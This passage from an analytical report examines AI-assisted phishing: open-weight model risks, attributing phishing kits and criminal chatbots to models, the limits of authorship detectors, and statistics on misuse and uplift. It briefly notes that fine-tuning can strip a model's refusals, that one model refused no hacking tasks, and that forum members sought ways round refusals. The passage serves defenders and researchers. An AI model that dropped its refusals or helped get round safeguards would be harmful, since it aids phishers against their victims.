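Critics worry more about developers losing control of their models. AISI recognises the benefits but considers the risk of misuse lasting, since a developer can't undo a release. Further training can remove a model's refusals, and some models refuse little to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, found that GLM-5.3 had no meaningful safeguards against misuse, though they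 accept that it can also help defenders.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people want a fake login page. Without open-weight models, 600 use a ready-made kit, 300 use a hosted chatbot and 100 give up. Once they can download a capable model, 250 of the chatbot users and 50 of those who would have given up use it instead.

The open-weight model has created only 50 new phishers, which supports its defenders' case. But another 250 phishers switched to it from the chatbot, and if the chatbot's provider would have caught one in five of them, 50 more people now escape detection. Counting only new phishers when comparing the model with existing tools would therefore miss half of the harm.

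The second group of 50 would be smaller if providers of hosted models rarely caught anyone. Monitoring is far from perfect, as the GTG-30006 case showed, but Anthropic eventually found that operator and warned others. It could not have done either if the operator had used a downloaded model.

Some people who use open-weight models run them on another company's servers. APT28's malware, for example, used an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face. A hosting company can keep records and cut off a customer, even though the weights are public.

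Developers can reduce the risk before they release a model's weights, while they still control them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. A delay can also give software companies time to fix flaws, although two weeks is a short time to do so.

By August 2026, the United States was considering a ban on open-weight models. A ban could stop law-abiding American companies from using new ones, but it would do very little to prevent basic phishing pages, because thousands of older models that can write them are already on people's computers and on hosting sites in several countries. The case for holding back a new model is stronger when it can do something older ones can't, such as build exploits or run a long campaign without supervision.

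## Tracing phishing code or a criminal service to a model

An investigator often starts with only a reported phishing page. Its code may contain signs of the tool that built it, the model that wrote it or the group that runs it, but a clue that identifies one of these may be useless for identifying the others. COINBAIT, a phishing kit that Google Threat Intelligence Group identified in November 2025, is a good example because Google published the clues along with its conclusions.

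### The clues in COINBAIT

The COINBAIT phishing kit imitated a large cryptocurrency exchange and collected passwords and recovery phrases, the lists of words that restore access to a wallet. Google concluded that the kit was built with Lovable, a website builder, and that some of the activity overlapped with UNC5356, a criminal group that phishes by text message and phone.

Two details pointed to Lovable. The code used a database component with Lovable's name in it, and the pages loaded images directly from Lovable's servers. The component is stronger evidence than the images, because a programmer working by hand would have little reason to include it, while any web page can load a picture from another site.

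Google also pointed to the style of the code. COINBAIT was a single-page application, which loads once and then redraws itself as the visitor moves around, and it had elaborate code for tracking each visitor. Google thinks models typically write code like this when given a general request for a website. The kit also contained wordy log messages of the kind developers use to check that a program works, including one recording that a password attempt had reached the database.

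Style alone is weak evidence that AI was involved, because professional developers also build single-page applications, and many forget to remove their log messages. If Lovable did produce the kit, a model wrote at least some of the code, so the style adds little evidence.

The log messages are much better for recognising other copies of the kit. Many begin with the same label, which Google uses to identify this family of code. An analyst who finds messages with this label on a new page has probably found another copy of COINBAIT, though it may have a different owner.

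The evidence linking COINBAIT to UNC5356 came from outside the code. COINBAIT used web domains that Google had already attributed to the group, and its infrastructure overlapped directly with the group's. Google has high confidence in this link, but only for part of the activity. It also saw some evidence that COINBAIT may be a service with several unrelated customers. In that case, UNC5356 might be one of them and might never have used Lovable.

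This would not be surprising, because phishers copy so much from each other. *PhishGen* (2026), a study of phishing sites written by language models, cites research in which 90% of phishing kits shared at least 90% of their code with another kit.

| Clue in COINBAIT | What it suggests | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Domains and infrastructure linked to UNC5356 | The group ran some of the pages | Strong for those pages |
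| Database component with Lovable's name | Lovable produced the kit | Strong |
| Images on Lovable's servers | Lovable produced the kit | Moderate |
| Elaborate structure and wordy log messages | A model wrote the code | Weak |

None of these clues identifies the model behind Lovable or the person who typed the requests. Lovable's records might identify both, and might also connect an account to an attack, as the shared email address did in OpenAI's Chinese-language case.

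A Lovable address can also mislead analysts, because some phishers use Lovable only for a page that redirects visitors, as in the Tycoon campaign. Proofpoint saw the same in most of the bank imitations it found. In one case, a Lovable CAPTCHA led to a separate phishing kit designed to defeat multi-factor login, which Proofpoint was still investigating. An analyst who looked only at the first address would have attributed the attack to the wrong tool.

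### An invented score and an invisible dashboard

Some public claims about AI-written code depend almost entirely on the code's style. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had used a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool. Their script bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication but still needed a valid password. Google had high confidence that a model had helped them find and exploit the flaw. The script contained many explanatory notes, detailed help menus and a severity score that Google thinks a model made up.

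The score is the most interesting of these clues. Security researchers rate flaws on a public scale from 0 to 10, but the tool's makers did not yet know about this flaw, so it should not have had an official rating. A criminal has no obvious reason to include a false rating, while models often invent details that similar documents usually contain. The score isn't conclusive, because the formula for the scale is public and a person could have estimated it. The neat notes and menus are even weaker evidence, since beginners learn to write them from textbooks.

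Even if a model wrote the script, a person could have found the flaw. Google's better argument that a model found it is based on the type of flaw. A programmer had built a mistaken assumption about trust into the tool, and Google says language models are good at noticing such errors, which conventional scanners tend to miss. Google does not think the criminals used Gemini, and it does not name another model.

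Microsoft (2025) also relied on style in its account of a phishing campaign it blocked that August. The emails carried an SVG file, an image format that can contain code, named to look like a PDF. Opening the file led to a CAPTCHA and, Microsoft believes, would then have led to a fake login page. The attackers put an invisible chart of business results in the file and disguised their code as a long string of words such as "revenue" and "shares", which a script decoded.

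The method was so unusual that Microsoft's analysts suspected AI. They asked Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant for security work, which concluded that a model or a tool using one had very likely written the file. It gave five reasons:

- Names in the code were long and descriptive, with random characters at the end.
- The structure was more elaborate than the job required.
- The comments were generic and used formal business language.
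- The disguise was thorough but formulaic.
- The file included formatting that was technically correct but unnecessary.

Several of these signs have other explanations. Ordinary programs for disguising code also produce random names, and an attacker who wanted the file to look like a business dashboard would want business language in the comments, whether a person or a model wrote them.

An AI assistant's opinion is also weak evidence unless someone has measured how often it is right, and Microsoft gives no such figure. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) asked another general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether code samples came from a person or a machine. Its best score was 62 out of 100, while random guessing scored 46.

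Microsoft could block the file without knowing who wrote it because the emails had the same address for sender and recipient, the attachment posed as a PDF, and the link led to a domain already associated with phishing.

Comments in code are more useful evidence when they reveal what someone asked a model to write. Google found that CANFAIL, malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations, contained comments saying that certain blocks of code were unused. Google thinks the attackers asked a model for harmless filler to hide the malicious parts, and that the model labelled the filler. A person trying to disguise a program probably wouldn't label the filler, so these comments are better evidence of a model than neat formatting is, although almost any model could have written them.

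### Automatic detectors

Researchers have tried to replace such judgements with measurements. One approach is to check how predictable a text is to a language model. Models tend to choose likely words, so their prose is often more predictable than a person's. But programming languages have such strict rules that people's code is predictable too.

*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) found that human and model code overlapped heavily on a measure of this kind, but were easier to tell apart when the measure accounted for the task. Every login form has a password box, for example, so the useful evidence about who wrote one is in the choices that the task leaves open.

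Other detectors learn from labelled examples, and researchers often grade them by macro F1. The F1 score for a category combines how often the detector is right when it chooses that category with the share of the category's samples it finds. Macro F1 is the average of these scores across categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

A detector described in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) scored 99.3 out of 100 on code like its training examples, but 84.5 on a test set with unfamiliar languages and kinds of program. A simpler system that relied on features of coding style, described in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), scored 67.35 on the same test set.

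Orel and colleagues built a harder test, with two million samples and code from 77 models. They trained detectors on code in Python, Java and C++, mostly solutions to programming exercises, then tested them on other languages and on research code and general software. These are the average scores:

| Code in the test | Macro F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Familiar language and purpose | 63 |
| New language, familiar purpose | 42 |
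| Familiar language, new purpose | 20 |
| New language and purpose | 21 |

The detectors' scores fell much more when the code's purpose changed than when its language changed. They would probably do poorly on phishing pages, because a fake bank site has little in common with a programming exercise. A detector trained on phishing kits might score better, but training it would require a collection of kits whose authorship is certain.

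Phishing kits also tend to mix old code with new. A separate test included hybrid samples, in which a model had rewritten or completed a person's code. The best detector labelled 58% of these as entirely model-written and only 39% as hybrid. According to *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025), existing detectors also perform poorly when someone renames variables or rearranges the code, though training a detector on altered examples helped considerably.

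Combining several detectors would not remove all the errors. Orel and colleagues found human-written samples that every detector in their main test mistook for a model's work, though the samples didn't look especially machine-like. They found no model-written sample that every detector missed.

### What a detector's alarm is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of model-written code and wrongly flags 5% of human code, and that models wrote 20% of the samples. The share of its alarms that are right is:

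**(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 = 82%**

The detector flags 220 of 1,000 samples, and people wrote 40 of those, so about 82% of the alarms are right. If models had written only 2% of the samples, only 27% of the alarms would be right, even with the same error rates. An investigator who doesn't know how much phishing code comes from models therefore can't tell how far to trust an alarm.

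Copying multiplies a detector's false alarms. If 50 kits contain the same old file and the detector wrongly labels it as model-written, the 50 false alarms look like 50 separate discoveries.

Even when a detector correctly flags code as written by a language model, the result does not identify the model or show that the author meant harm. The detector could flag a bank's real login page if a developer wrote it with a chatbot, and it should not flag a phishing kit written by hand.

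### Identifying the particular model

Some detectors try to name the model as well. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, had DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT solve the same 2,869 programming exercises in four languages. Because the models had all done the same work, the researchers could estimate what their answers had in common and subtract it:

**style = whole program − what the task requires**

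Each term is a list of 768 numbers that a neural network calculates from the code. The network is trained to produce similar "task" lists for different models' answers to the same exercise, and to identify the model from what remains after the subtraction.

When the researchers used only the task part, the network identified the right model 25% of the time, the same as guessing among the four models. This suggests that the style had ended up in the other part, as they intended. But the subtraction helped very little. On Java code without comments, accuracy rose from 92.7% to 93.2%.

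Across the four languages, the method scored about 93 out of 100 on code without comments and 98 on code with them. It did worse on a language it hadn't been trained on. After training on the other three, it identified the author of Python code only 70% of the time without comments and 93% with them. Models apparently write comments in a similar style across programming languages. But comments are the easiest part of a program to delete, so investigators may not have them to work with.

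Simple exercises were often harder to attribute than difficult ones, perhaps because models tend to give nearly the same standard answer to the simple ones. A basic login form could be hard to attribute for the same reason.

Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) studied code closer to phishing software in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*. They asked 20 models to write web server programs for 250 tasks, ten times per task. Their best classifier identified the right model 88.5% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. An earlier study of C programs, *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), reached about 95% accuracy with five models.

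Tihanyi and colleagues then altered the JavaScript programs. In a faster version of the test, accuracy in telling the 20 models apart was 86% on the original code, 84% after software had shortened the names, and 80% on code that they had disguised and then partly restored. Much of each model's fingerprint must therefore lie in the program's structure. One of the clearest differences between models was how data moved through the code.

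The classifier always chooses one of those 20 models, so it would attribute a phishing page from any other model to the wrong source. This limits its use to investigators, who can't assume that a page came from one of the 20. Tihanyi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they did not test whether someone could deliberately imitate another model's style.

Orel and colleagues' results are much less encouraging. They asked detectors to sort code into 11 families of models, such as Qwen and Llama, plus human authors. The best detector scored 33 out of 100. The average score was about 15 on code from models that had appeared in training and 5 on code from new models in the same families. A real investigation is probably more like this test, because the purpose of the code varies and the code may come from a newly released model.

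A high accuracy figure can also be misleading. Chauhan and Nur trained a system in the usual way to identify ten model families, and it was right 88.4% of the time. But people had written 88.4% of the samples, so labeling every sample "human" would have been just as accurate. The system's macro F1 was 8.6 out of 100. Giving the rarer categories more weight in training raised this to 34.5, which is still too low to rely on in court.

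Even a perfect classifier of this kind would identify only the model that wrote the code, not the training documents from which the model learned to write it.

### How researchers traced criminal chatbots

A criminal chatbot is easier to trace than a finished web page, because an investigator can send it requests. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 malicious AI services from 2023. Criminals sold 14 on underground markets and forums. The other 198 were projects on Poe and FlowGPT, sites where people publish their own chatbots. About 17% of the 212 offered to create scam websites.

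The researchers identified eight backend models. Four were from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003) and two from Anthropic (Claude-instant and Claude-2). The other two, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, were derived from Meta's Llama models.

The 198 projects were easy to trace because their pages on Poe and FlowGPT listed the model. For the commercial services, the researchers first needed working copies, so they got two for free and bought seven. Two of the nine came as source code that named an OpenAI model, and web pages or network traffic revealed the models behind some of the others.

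That left three services with suggestive but uncertain clues. DarkGPT's chat window named Davinci-003, EscapeGPT's traffic mentioned GPT-3.5, and FreedomGPT's download link led to Luna. A seller could fake any of these, so Lin and colleagues also compared the services' answers with those of known models:

1. They chose six candidate models.
2. They sent each candidate the same 20 requests for malicious code many times, with different settings for randomness, and collected 15,114 answers.
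3. They converted the text and code in each answer into numbers and trained a classifier to tell the candidates apart. It had precision and recall of 0.87, so about 87% of its identifications were correct.
4. They ran the classifier on answers from the three services.

The classifier chose Davinci-003 for DarkGPT, GPT-3.5 for EscapeGPT and Luna for FreedomGPT, which matched the earlier clues in every case. This agreement is more convincing than the classifier's result alone, because the classifier had to pick one of the six candidates even if the true backend was not among them.

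Later events supported the finding about DarkGPT. OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 in January 2024, and DarkGPT stopped working. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT, the two services whose source code named those models, also stopped working.

### WormGPT and Xanthorox

Lin and colleagues could not do the same for WormGPT, one of the best-known criminal chatbots, because they paid for it and never received access. Other buyers complained on underground forums that they had not received access either. WormGPT's two cryptocurrency addresses took in $28,325 between July 20 and September 12, 2023. The payments are good evidence that people wanted such a product, but they don't show that WormGPT had a model behind it, because a seller can take payments without delivering a chatbot.

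WormGPT's operators later announced that they were closing it because of media pressure. By then the name had commercial value, and the seller of EscapeGPT had advertised his product as cheaper and better than WormGPT. Anyone can put the name on a new chatbot, so investigators need to identify the backend of each later "WormGPT" separately.

Xanthorox worked, but it ran on Gemini and other commercial products instead of the custom model its sellers advertised. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the sellers had used open-source tools to connect it to these products. Google doesn't explain how it traced the service or name the other products. It disabled the accounts and developer projects associated with Xanthorox, so it must have traced at least part of the service to its own platform.

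Few criminals manage to build their own model, so an investigator who finds a new "custom" criminal AI should suspect that it is an ordinary model under another name.

Xanthorox uses several products behind one chatbot, so tracing a phishing page to Xanthorox would not identify the model that wrote it. Gemini might have written one page and a competitor's model the next. Sellers can also replace a model without telling customers. To trace a particular page to a model, an investigator would need the service's own logs or a matching request in a provider's records. If the sellers had used stolen keys, the provider's records would lead first to the keys' owners.

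### Testing whether one model descends from another

The model identified as a backend may itself derive from another model. A downloaded model with an unfamiliar name could be an altered copy of a well-known one, or its developer could have trained it on another model's answers.

The most reliable test for an altered copy is to compare the weights. Developers usually start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights even if they learn similar skills. Fine-tuning normally changes the existing weights only slightly. One way to compare two sets of weights, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

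**similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)**

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching weights. The denominator is the length of *a* times the length of *b*, where each length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The result is close to 1 if the weights have nearly the same pattern and usually close to 0 if they are unrelated.

If a model had only three weights, 2, −1 and 3, a suspected copy with weights 2.1, −0.9 and 3 would have a similarity of 0.999 to it. An unrelated model with weights −1, 2 and 1 would have a similarity of −0.11. Three weights could match by accident, but with billions of weights, a near-perfect match is practically impossible unless the models are related.

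Someone trying to hide a copied model can rearrange its units without changing its answers, so a careful test must also check for rearranged matches. A merged model may resemble several parents. The test can't detect distillation into a model that started from its own random weights, because distillation copies a model's answers rather than its weights.

Researchers who can see only a model's answers can check whether it shares unusual answers with its suspected teacher. Suppose they choose 20 questions to which the teacher gives an unusual wrong answer, and unrelated models give the same wrong answer to each question 10% of the time. If the suspected student gives it for 8 of the 20, and the questions are independent, the probability that an unrelated model would match at least that many is about 1 in 2,400.

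This would rule out coincidence, but both models could still have learned the mistakes from the same web pages or from a third model. The test also doesn't show which model came first, although release dates may help. A model introducing itself as Claude is weaker evidence, because its training data could include some of the many conversations with Claude posted online.

Coding style is a less precise guide to which model another descends from. The best detector in Orel and colleagues' test attributed more than half of Gemini's code to Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. The researchers think this reflects similarities between the two families. But the detector also attributed code from Mistral's models to IBM's Granite family more often than to Mistral. A resemblance may therefore reflect a relationship between two models or just a weakness in the detector.

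All these tests need access to the right model, which undisclosed rerouting can prevent.

### The traces each route leaves

How a phisher gets access to a model determines which records exist and who holds them. This table lists distilled models separately because their style can mislead investigators, but phishers access them through one of the other routes.

| Route | Traces | Who can see them | What misleads |
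|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Account details and conversation; leftover comments in the code | The provider; police who seize the user's device; anyone with the code, for the comments | Later editing; a kit's user may not be its author |
| Website builder | Project and account records; component names and image addresses | The builder's company; anyone who inspects the page, for the names and addresses | Copied projects; a site that only redirects visitors |
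| Stolen key | Requests and times logged under the owner's name; a reseller's relay records | The provider; sometimes the owner; police who seize the relay | The owner looks responsible; the reseller may have substituted another model |
| Open weights | Model file, saved conversations and download history | Police who seize the computer; the hosting company, if the model ran on a rented server | Altered or renamed copies; code in the style of a parent model |
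| Distilled model | Records of the phisher's requests; separate records of the copying; a resemblance to the teacher | The student's host or user; the teacher's provider, for the copying | The style points to the teacher, whose provider has no record of the phisher |

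## How common the misuse is and how much it adds

Investigators can rarely tell whether a language model wrote a phishing page, or which one did, so nobody has a direct count of AI-written phishing code. The available figures count other things, such as banned accounts, forum threads, reported emails and clicks. Some help show how many offenders use language models, but fewer help measure uplift, which is how much more an offender achieves with a model than without one.

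Frequent misuse of a language model does not imply that it adds much to what phishers could already do. A phisher may ask a chatbot for help every day and gain almost nothing, because a ready-made kit would have worked just as well.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on use. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify under ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, so the sample is neither complete nor random. They summarised each account's activity and matched the summary to the catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

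| What the account holders did | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Used Claude Code | 80% |
| Developed tools for attacks, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguised files or code | 65% |
| Moved from one computer to another inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

The researchers also scored each account for risk. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Searching for accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more common, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues think offenders were starting to use Claude less for preparation and more during attacks.

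The 8.6% fall is weak evidence about phishing code. In ATT&CK, "Phishing" means sending deceptive messages to get into a system, so someone who only built a fake login page might be counted under tool development instead. It is also unclear whether the fall is in percentage points or relative to the earlier figure. If half the accounts had used phishing in the first six months, the share in the second six would be 41.4% if the fall is in percentage points, or 45.7% if it is relative.

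### What the banned accounts cannot show

Anthropic can ban only the people it catches, so a change in its sample of banned users may come from a change in detection. Suppose 1,000 low-risk offenders and 500 higher-risk ones used Claude in each half of the year. Suppose also that Anthropic caught a quarter of each group in the first half, then a quarter of the low-risk offenders and 64% of the higher-risk ones in the second.

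| | Low-risk offenders caught | Higher-risk offenders caught | Higher-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 250 | 125 | 33% |
| Second half | 250 | 320 | 56% |

These invented numbers show the same rise as the published ones, even though offenders' behavior doesn't change. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also saw more requests for help with activity inside victims' networks, which suggests that some of the overall increase was real, but better detection could explain part of that rise too.

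Choosing accounts with plenty of detail probably distorts the sample too. Half of the accounts had used Claude for at least 16 techniques. Someone who opened a free account, asked for one bank login page and left would be much harder to classify. A coding agent also tends to leave a longer record than a short chat, so the 80% figure for Claude Code may be higher than its share among all offenders who use Claude.

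The risk score doesn't measure success either. A person with working malware and no known victims can still score highly, so the rise to 56% doesn't mean that more attacks succeeded.

Finally, the study has no suitable total to compare the 832 accounts with. Nobody knows how many active phishers there are, so the study can't show what share of them use Claude.

### Verizon's use of the same evidence

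Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study of security incidents, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Its figures on offenders' use of AI come from a separate analysis. Verizon worked with Anthropic to analyse 793 offenders who had used Claude between March 2025 and February 2026, according to *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst* (jcmunera, 2026), a blog post about the study.

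The two publications are not independent evidence, because both rely on people Anthropic caught. Verizon credits Guru and Klein, two of the three researchers behind the 832-account study, as research partners. The results are naturally similar, with Verizon's median offender using AI for 15 techniques, compared with 16 in Anthropic's study.

Verizon reports that for the typical AI-assisted tool, investigators already knew of 55 pieces of malware that did the same job. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Offenders were mostly asking for things that already existed, which limits how much the model could have added, though it may have saved them time or money.

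Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system, according to theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm. The figure describes what offenders asked Claude about when they wanted access, not the share of phishing attacks or break-ins that used AI.

Phishing was the way in for 16% of breaches, the same share as a year earlier. That share should have grown if AI had made phishing far more effective than other methods. But the total number of phishing breaches could still have risen, and the breach data only cover incidents through October 31, 2025. Verizon judged that AI's main effect was to automate and scale up familiar techniques, but warned that rapid progress might already have made this judgement out of date (CGTN (2026)).

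### What offenders tell each other

Researchers can use forums to study offenders whom no provider has caught. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a Cambridge University archive of cybercrime forums for AI-related words and found 97,895 threads started between November 1, 2022 and December 10, 2025.

Many of these threads had little to do with AI, because the search words included "model" and "prompt". The researchers read 3,203 of the threads closely. They chose 300 at random across forums and dates and another 300 to cover the range of topics. They used an open-weight language model to select the remaining 2,603, which seemed to be about programming with AI. About 80% of those were relevant, which suggests that roughly 2% of the 97,895 threads discussed AI programming, although the model may have missed some.

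The researchers found much interest in chatbots but little sign that they helped. Experienced programmers used them much as they had used web searches and reference sheets, to fix errors and write routine code. Beginners struggled because they could not tell why the code failed, and ready-made scripts usually worked better for them. People discussed criminal chatbots at length but gave almost no accounts of anyone using one successfully.

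Offenders had more success with AI in businesses that already depended on producing huge amounts of cheap content, such as spam websites that earn advertising money. Even there, people reported doing a lot of editing by hand.

Safeguards seemed to help. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways to get past refusals were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues concluded that even imperfect safeguards make misuse more expensive and harder to scale up, and their main advice to governments and industry was "don't panic".

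These findings may apply less well to phishing pages than to malware. One forum member warned that AI was eroding programmers' skills, but thought it might be good enough for phishing, where code quality matters less. Others complained that AI-built websites looked fine but had messy code that hurt their search rankings. Search rankings hardly matter to a phisher whose victims arrive through a link in an email.

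Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, reached a similar conclusion from a smaller sample. A security company's search tool returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025, and the researchers kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 21 forums. They judged that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity", with a small core of innovators who disagreed about which tools to use. These offenders saw more promise in scams and social engineering than in writing malware.

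A sample of Claude accounts could miss much of the misuse. In the same study, of 61 threads that discussed legal AI products, 32 mentioned ChatGPT, 17 DeepSeek and 12 Claude. Forum members considered Claude relatively hard to misuse, so those who persisted with it may have been unusually determined or skilled.

### Private groups and newer agents

Forum studies can miss the most capable offenders. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone could join, and acknowledge that closed groups may behave differently. State-backed groups such as GTG-20006, which built a phishing platform with Claude, would have no reason to advertise their methods on open forums.

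Dupont and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their sources included forums that vet new members or admit them by invitation. Nearly half of their threads came from two such forums, XSS and Exploit.in, and the discussions were still mostly exploratory. But an offender with a profitable method may hide it from fellow members too, and some of the posters may have been undercover security analysts.

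Hughes and colleagues reply that useful methods tend to spread. If AI were transforming cybercrime, they would expect people to sell tools, guides and support for it, but they found no serious malware or tools for sale that included a language model. This argument is reasonable for ordinary offenders, who buy much of what they use, but weaker for groups that build their own tools and never sell them.

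The dates are a bigger problem, because neither study covers the stronger models and agents of 2026. Dupont and colleagues' threads end in July 2025, and Hughes and colleagues' end in early December 2025. Within months, researchers had described two phishing services with built-in AI, Bluekit and EvilTokens, the kind of market that Hughes and colleagues had looked for and not found. Their conclusion may have been right for 2025 but out of date by spring 2026.

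The dates don't fully explain the disagreement, though, because the forum threads overlap with Anthropic's study by about nine months. Both accounts of that period could be right. Hundreds of people could have been using Claude Code for attacks while most forum members got little from AI, and the people Anthropic caught could have used it heavily without gaining much over older tools.

### Figures for AI-written phishing emails

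Security companies publish much larger numbers. Hoxhunt, which trains employees to recognise phishing, reported that AI-generated attacks rose from 4% of the total to 56% in December 2025 (Manufacturing Business Technology's *AI-Generated Phishing Attacks Surged by 14X* (2026)). The total includes only emails that got past filters and that users then reported.

If 4% of reported emails were AI-generated at first and the number of other emails stayed constant, the number of AI-generated emails would have to grow about thirtyfold in roughly a month to reach a 56% share, from 4 to about 122 for every 96 other emails. A few very large campaigns over the holidays could have caused that growth. A new method of detecting AI could also have raised the measured share, and the article does not explain how Hoxhunt identified AI-generated emails.

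Kaseya, which sells email security software, says 83% of phishing emails use AI in some way. According to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026), Kaseya took the figure from unspecified "industry research", and the article gives no method. Hoxhunt's figure was under 5% for most of 2025, so the two companies must have been counting very different things. An email might count as using AI "in some way" if a chatbot corrected its grammar, while Hoxhunt may have required stronger signs of AI use.

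Both companies sell protection against phishing, so it matters that they did not give their methods. Dupont and colleagues cite a cautionary example from outside the industry. A report from MIT's Sloan School of Management claimed that 80% of ransomware used AI, and experienced security professionals quickly debunked it.

Even if these figures were accurate, they would describe messages, not code. A model may have written only the email, which could lead to a phishing kit from 2019, or only the page that the email leads to. In Hoxhunt's data, only 43% of the AI-generated emails contained a malicious link. Others had an attachment or a phone number.

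Evidence about the phishing page itself is much rarer. In early 2026, Cisco Talos investigated a phishing campaign against public administration in which the attackers used Softr, an AI service for building web applications. The team's *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) calls this the first time it had documented an attacker using a specific AI tool in a phishing campaign. The team could have missed AI-built pages in earlier cases.

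The official crime figures in these sources don't measure how often criminals use AI for phishing. ITPro reports that phishing accounts for 26% of cybercrime complaints to the FBI, but this figure includes phishing done with and without AI. Victims could seldom supply that information anyway, because someone who types a password into a fake bank page usually can't tell who or what wrote it.

### The 1,380% rise in device-code phishing

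Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* (2026) attributes much of the 1,380% rise in device-code phishing to EvilTokens, a subscription service with AI features. Huntress measured the rise by counting attacks, but only those on its own customers. The later figure was 14.8 times the earlier one, though the first period covered six months and the second only four. If Huntress compared totals, the monthly rate rose by a factor of about 22.

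A 1,380% increase can start from a small number, such as ten attacks rising to 148. Microsoft (2026) said that in the first quarter of the year, device-code phishing was not yet as large as the other trends the company was following. The growth seems real, because another company, Push Security, found about 37.5 times as many device-code phishing pages in early 2026 (ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026)). That figure counts pages, so it need not match a count of attacks.

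The use of individual phishing methods also changes quickly. Attacks using QR codes fell from 18.7 million in March 2026 to 8.3 million by June, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). A sharp rise in one method may mean that criminals have switched from another, in which case total phishing might hardly change.

Huntress has less direct evidence for AI's role. In one wave of attacks on 344 organisations, no two lures were the same, and the company took this as a sign that AI had personalised them. That is plausible, especially as the service offered AI-written messages. But a simple program that inserts names, job titles and invoice numbers into templates can also make every email different, so the variation alone does not show how the attackers produced it.

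| Claim about the attacks | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| Device-code phishing rose by 1,380% | Count of attacks on Huntress' customers |
| No two lures in one wave were identical | Comparison of messages to 344 organisations |
| AI personalised the lures | Inference from the differences and the service's AI features |
| AI caused the rise | No comparison with a similar service without AI |
| AI wrote the service's code | Not tested |

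The last two claims matter most for uplift. EvilTokens combined AI with a convenient subscription, hosting on reputable platforms and a sign-in method that many defences did not account for. Any of these could have attracted customers. When Huntress blocked the infrastructure it had identified, activity fell, but similar attacks appeared on other services within weeks (Expert Insights, *Huntress Reports 1,380% Surge in AI-Powered Device Code Phishing*, 2026). Cheap, replaceable hosting was evidently important, however much the AI contributed.

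### An experiment on 101 people

A controlled experiment can measure uplift more directly. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of phishing email. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages, and the intervals show the uncertainty from such small groups.

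| Email | People who clicked | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adapted to get past filters | 12% (3 of 26) | 4–29% |
| Written by human experts | 54% (13 of 24) | 35–72% |
| Researched, written and sent by AI | 54% (14 of 26) | 35–71% |
| AI, with people correcting its work | 56% (14 of 25) | 37–73% |

The AI emails clearly did better than the spam. They did about as well as the experts' email, but the groups were too small to rule out a large difference in either direction.

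The comparison with experts is also uneven, because the experts wrote one message about a research project that would suit many academics, while the AI looked up each person online and wrote an individual email. A formatting mistake changed the link in 11 of the experts' 24 emails. Of the people who received those emails, 72% clicked, compared with 38% (5 of 13) of the rest. The difference may be chance, but without the mistake the AI might have come out ahead.

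The time savings were more obvious. The researchers took about 34 minutes to research a person and write an email by hand, but under three minutes to check and correct the AI's work. The fully automated version needed no human work on individual emails and cost about four cents per email. Although the paper appeared in February 2026, the experiment used models from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

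Microsoft has publicised the same pair of figures, 54% for AI-generated phishing and 12% for ordinary phishing, and ITPro repeats them from Kaseya's report without naming a source. They exactly match the results for two of the four groups in Heiding and colleagues' experiment, which is very probably their source. If so, a result from 52 people at universities is being repeated as a general claim about phishing. The claim also leaves out the human experts, who did just as well as the AI. The 54% therefore shows how effective a personalised or carefully written email is, and AI makes such emails much cheaper to produce.

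### Why clicks say little about code

The links in the experiment led to a survey. There was no fake login page and nobody typed in a password, so the results cannot show whether a model helps someone build a phishing page. A click is only one step in a theft:

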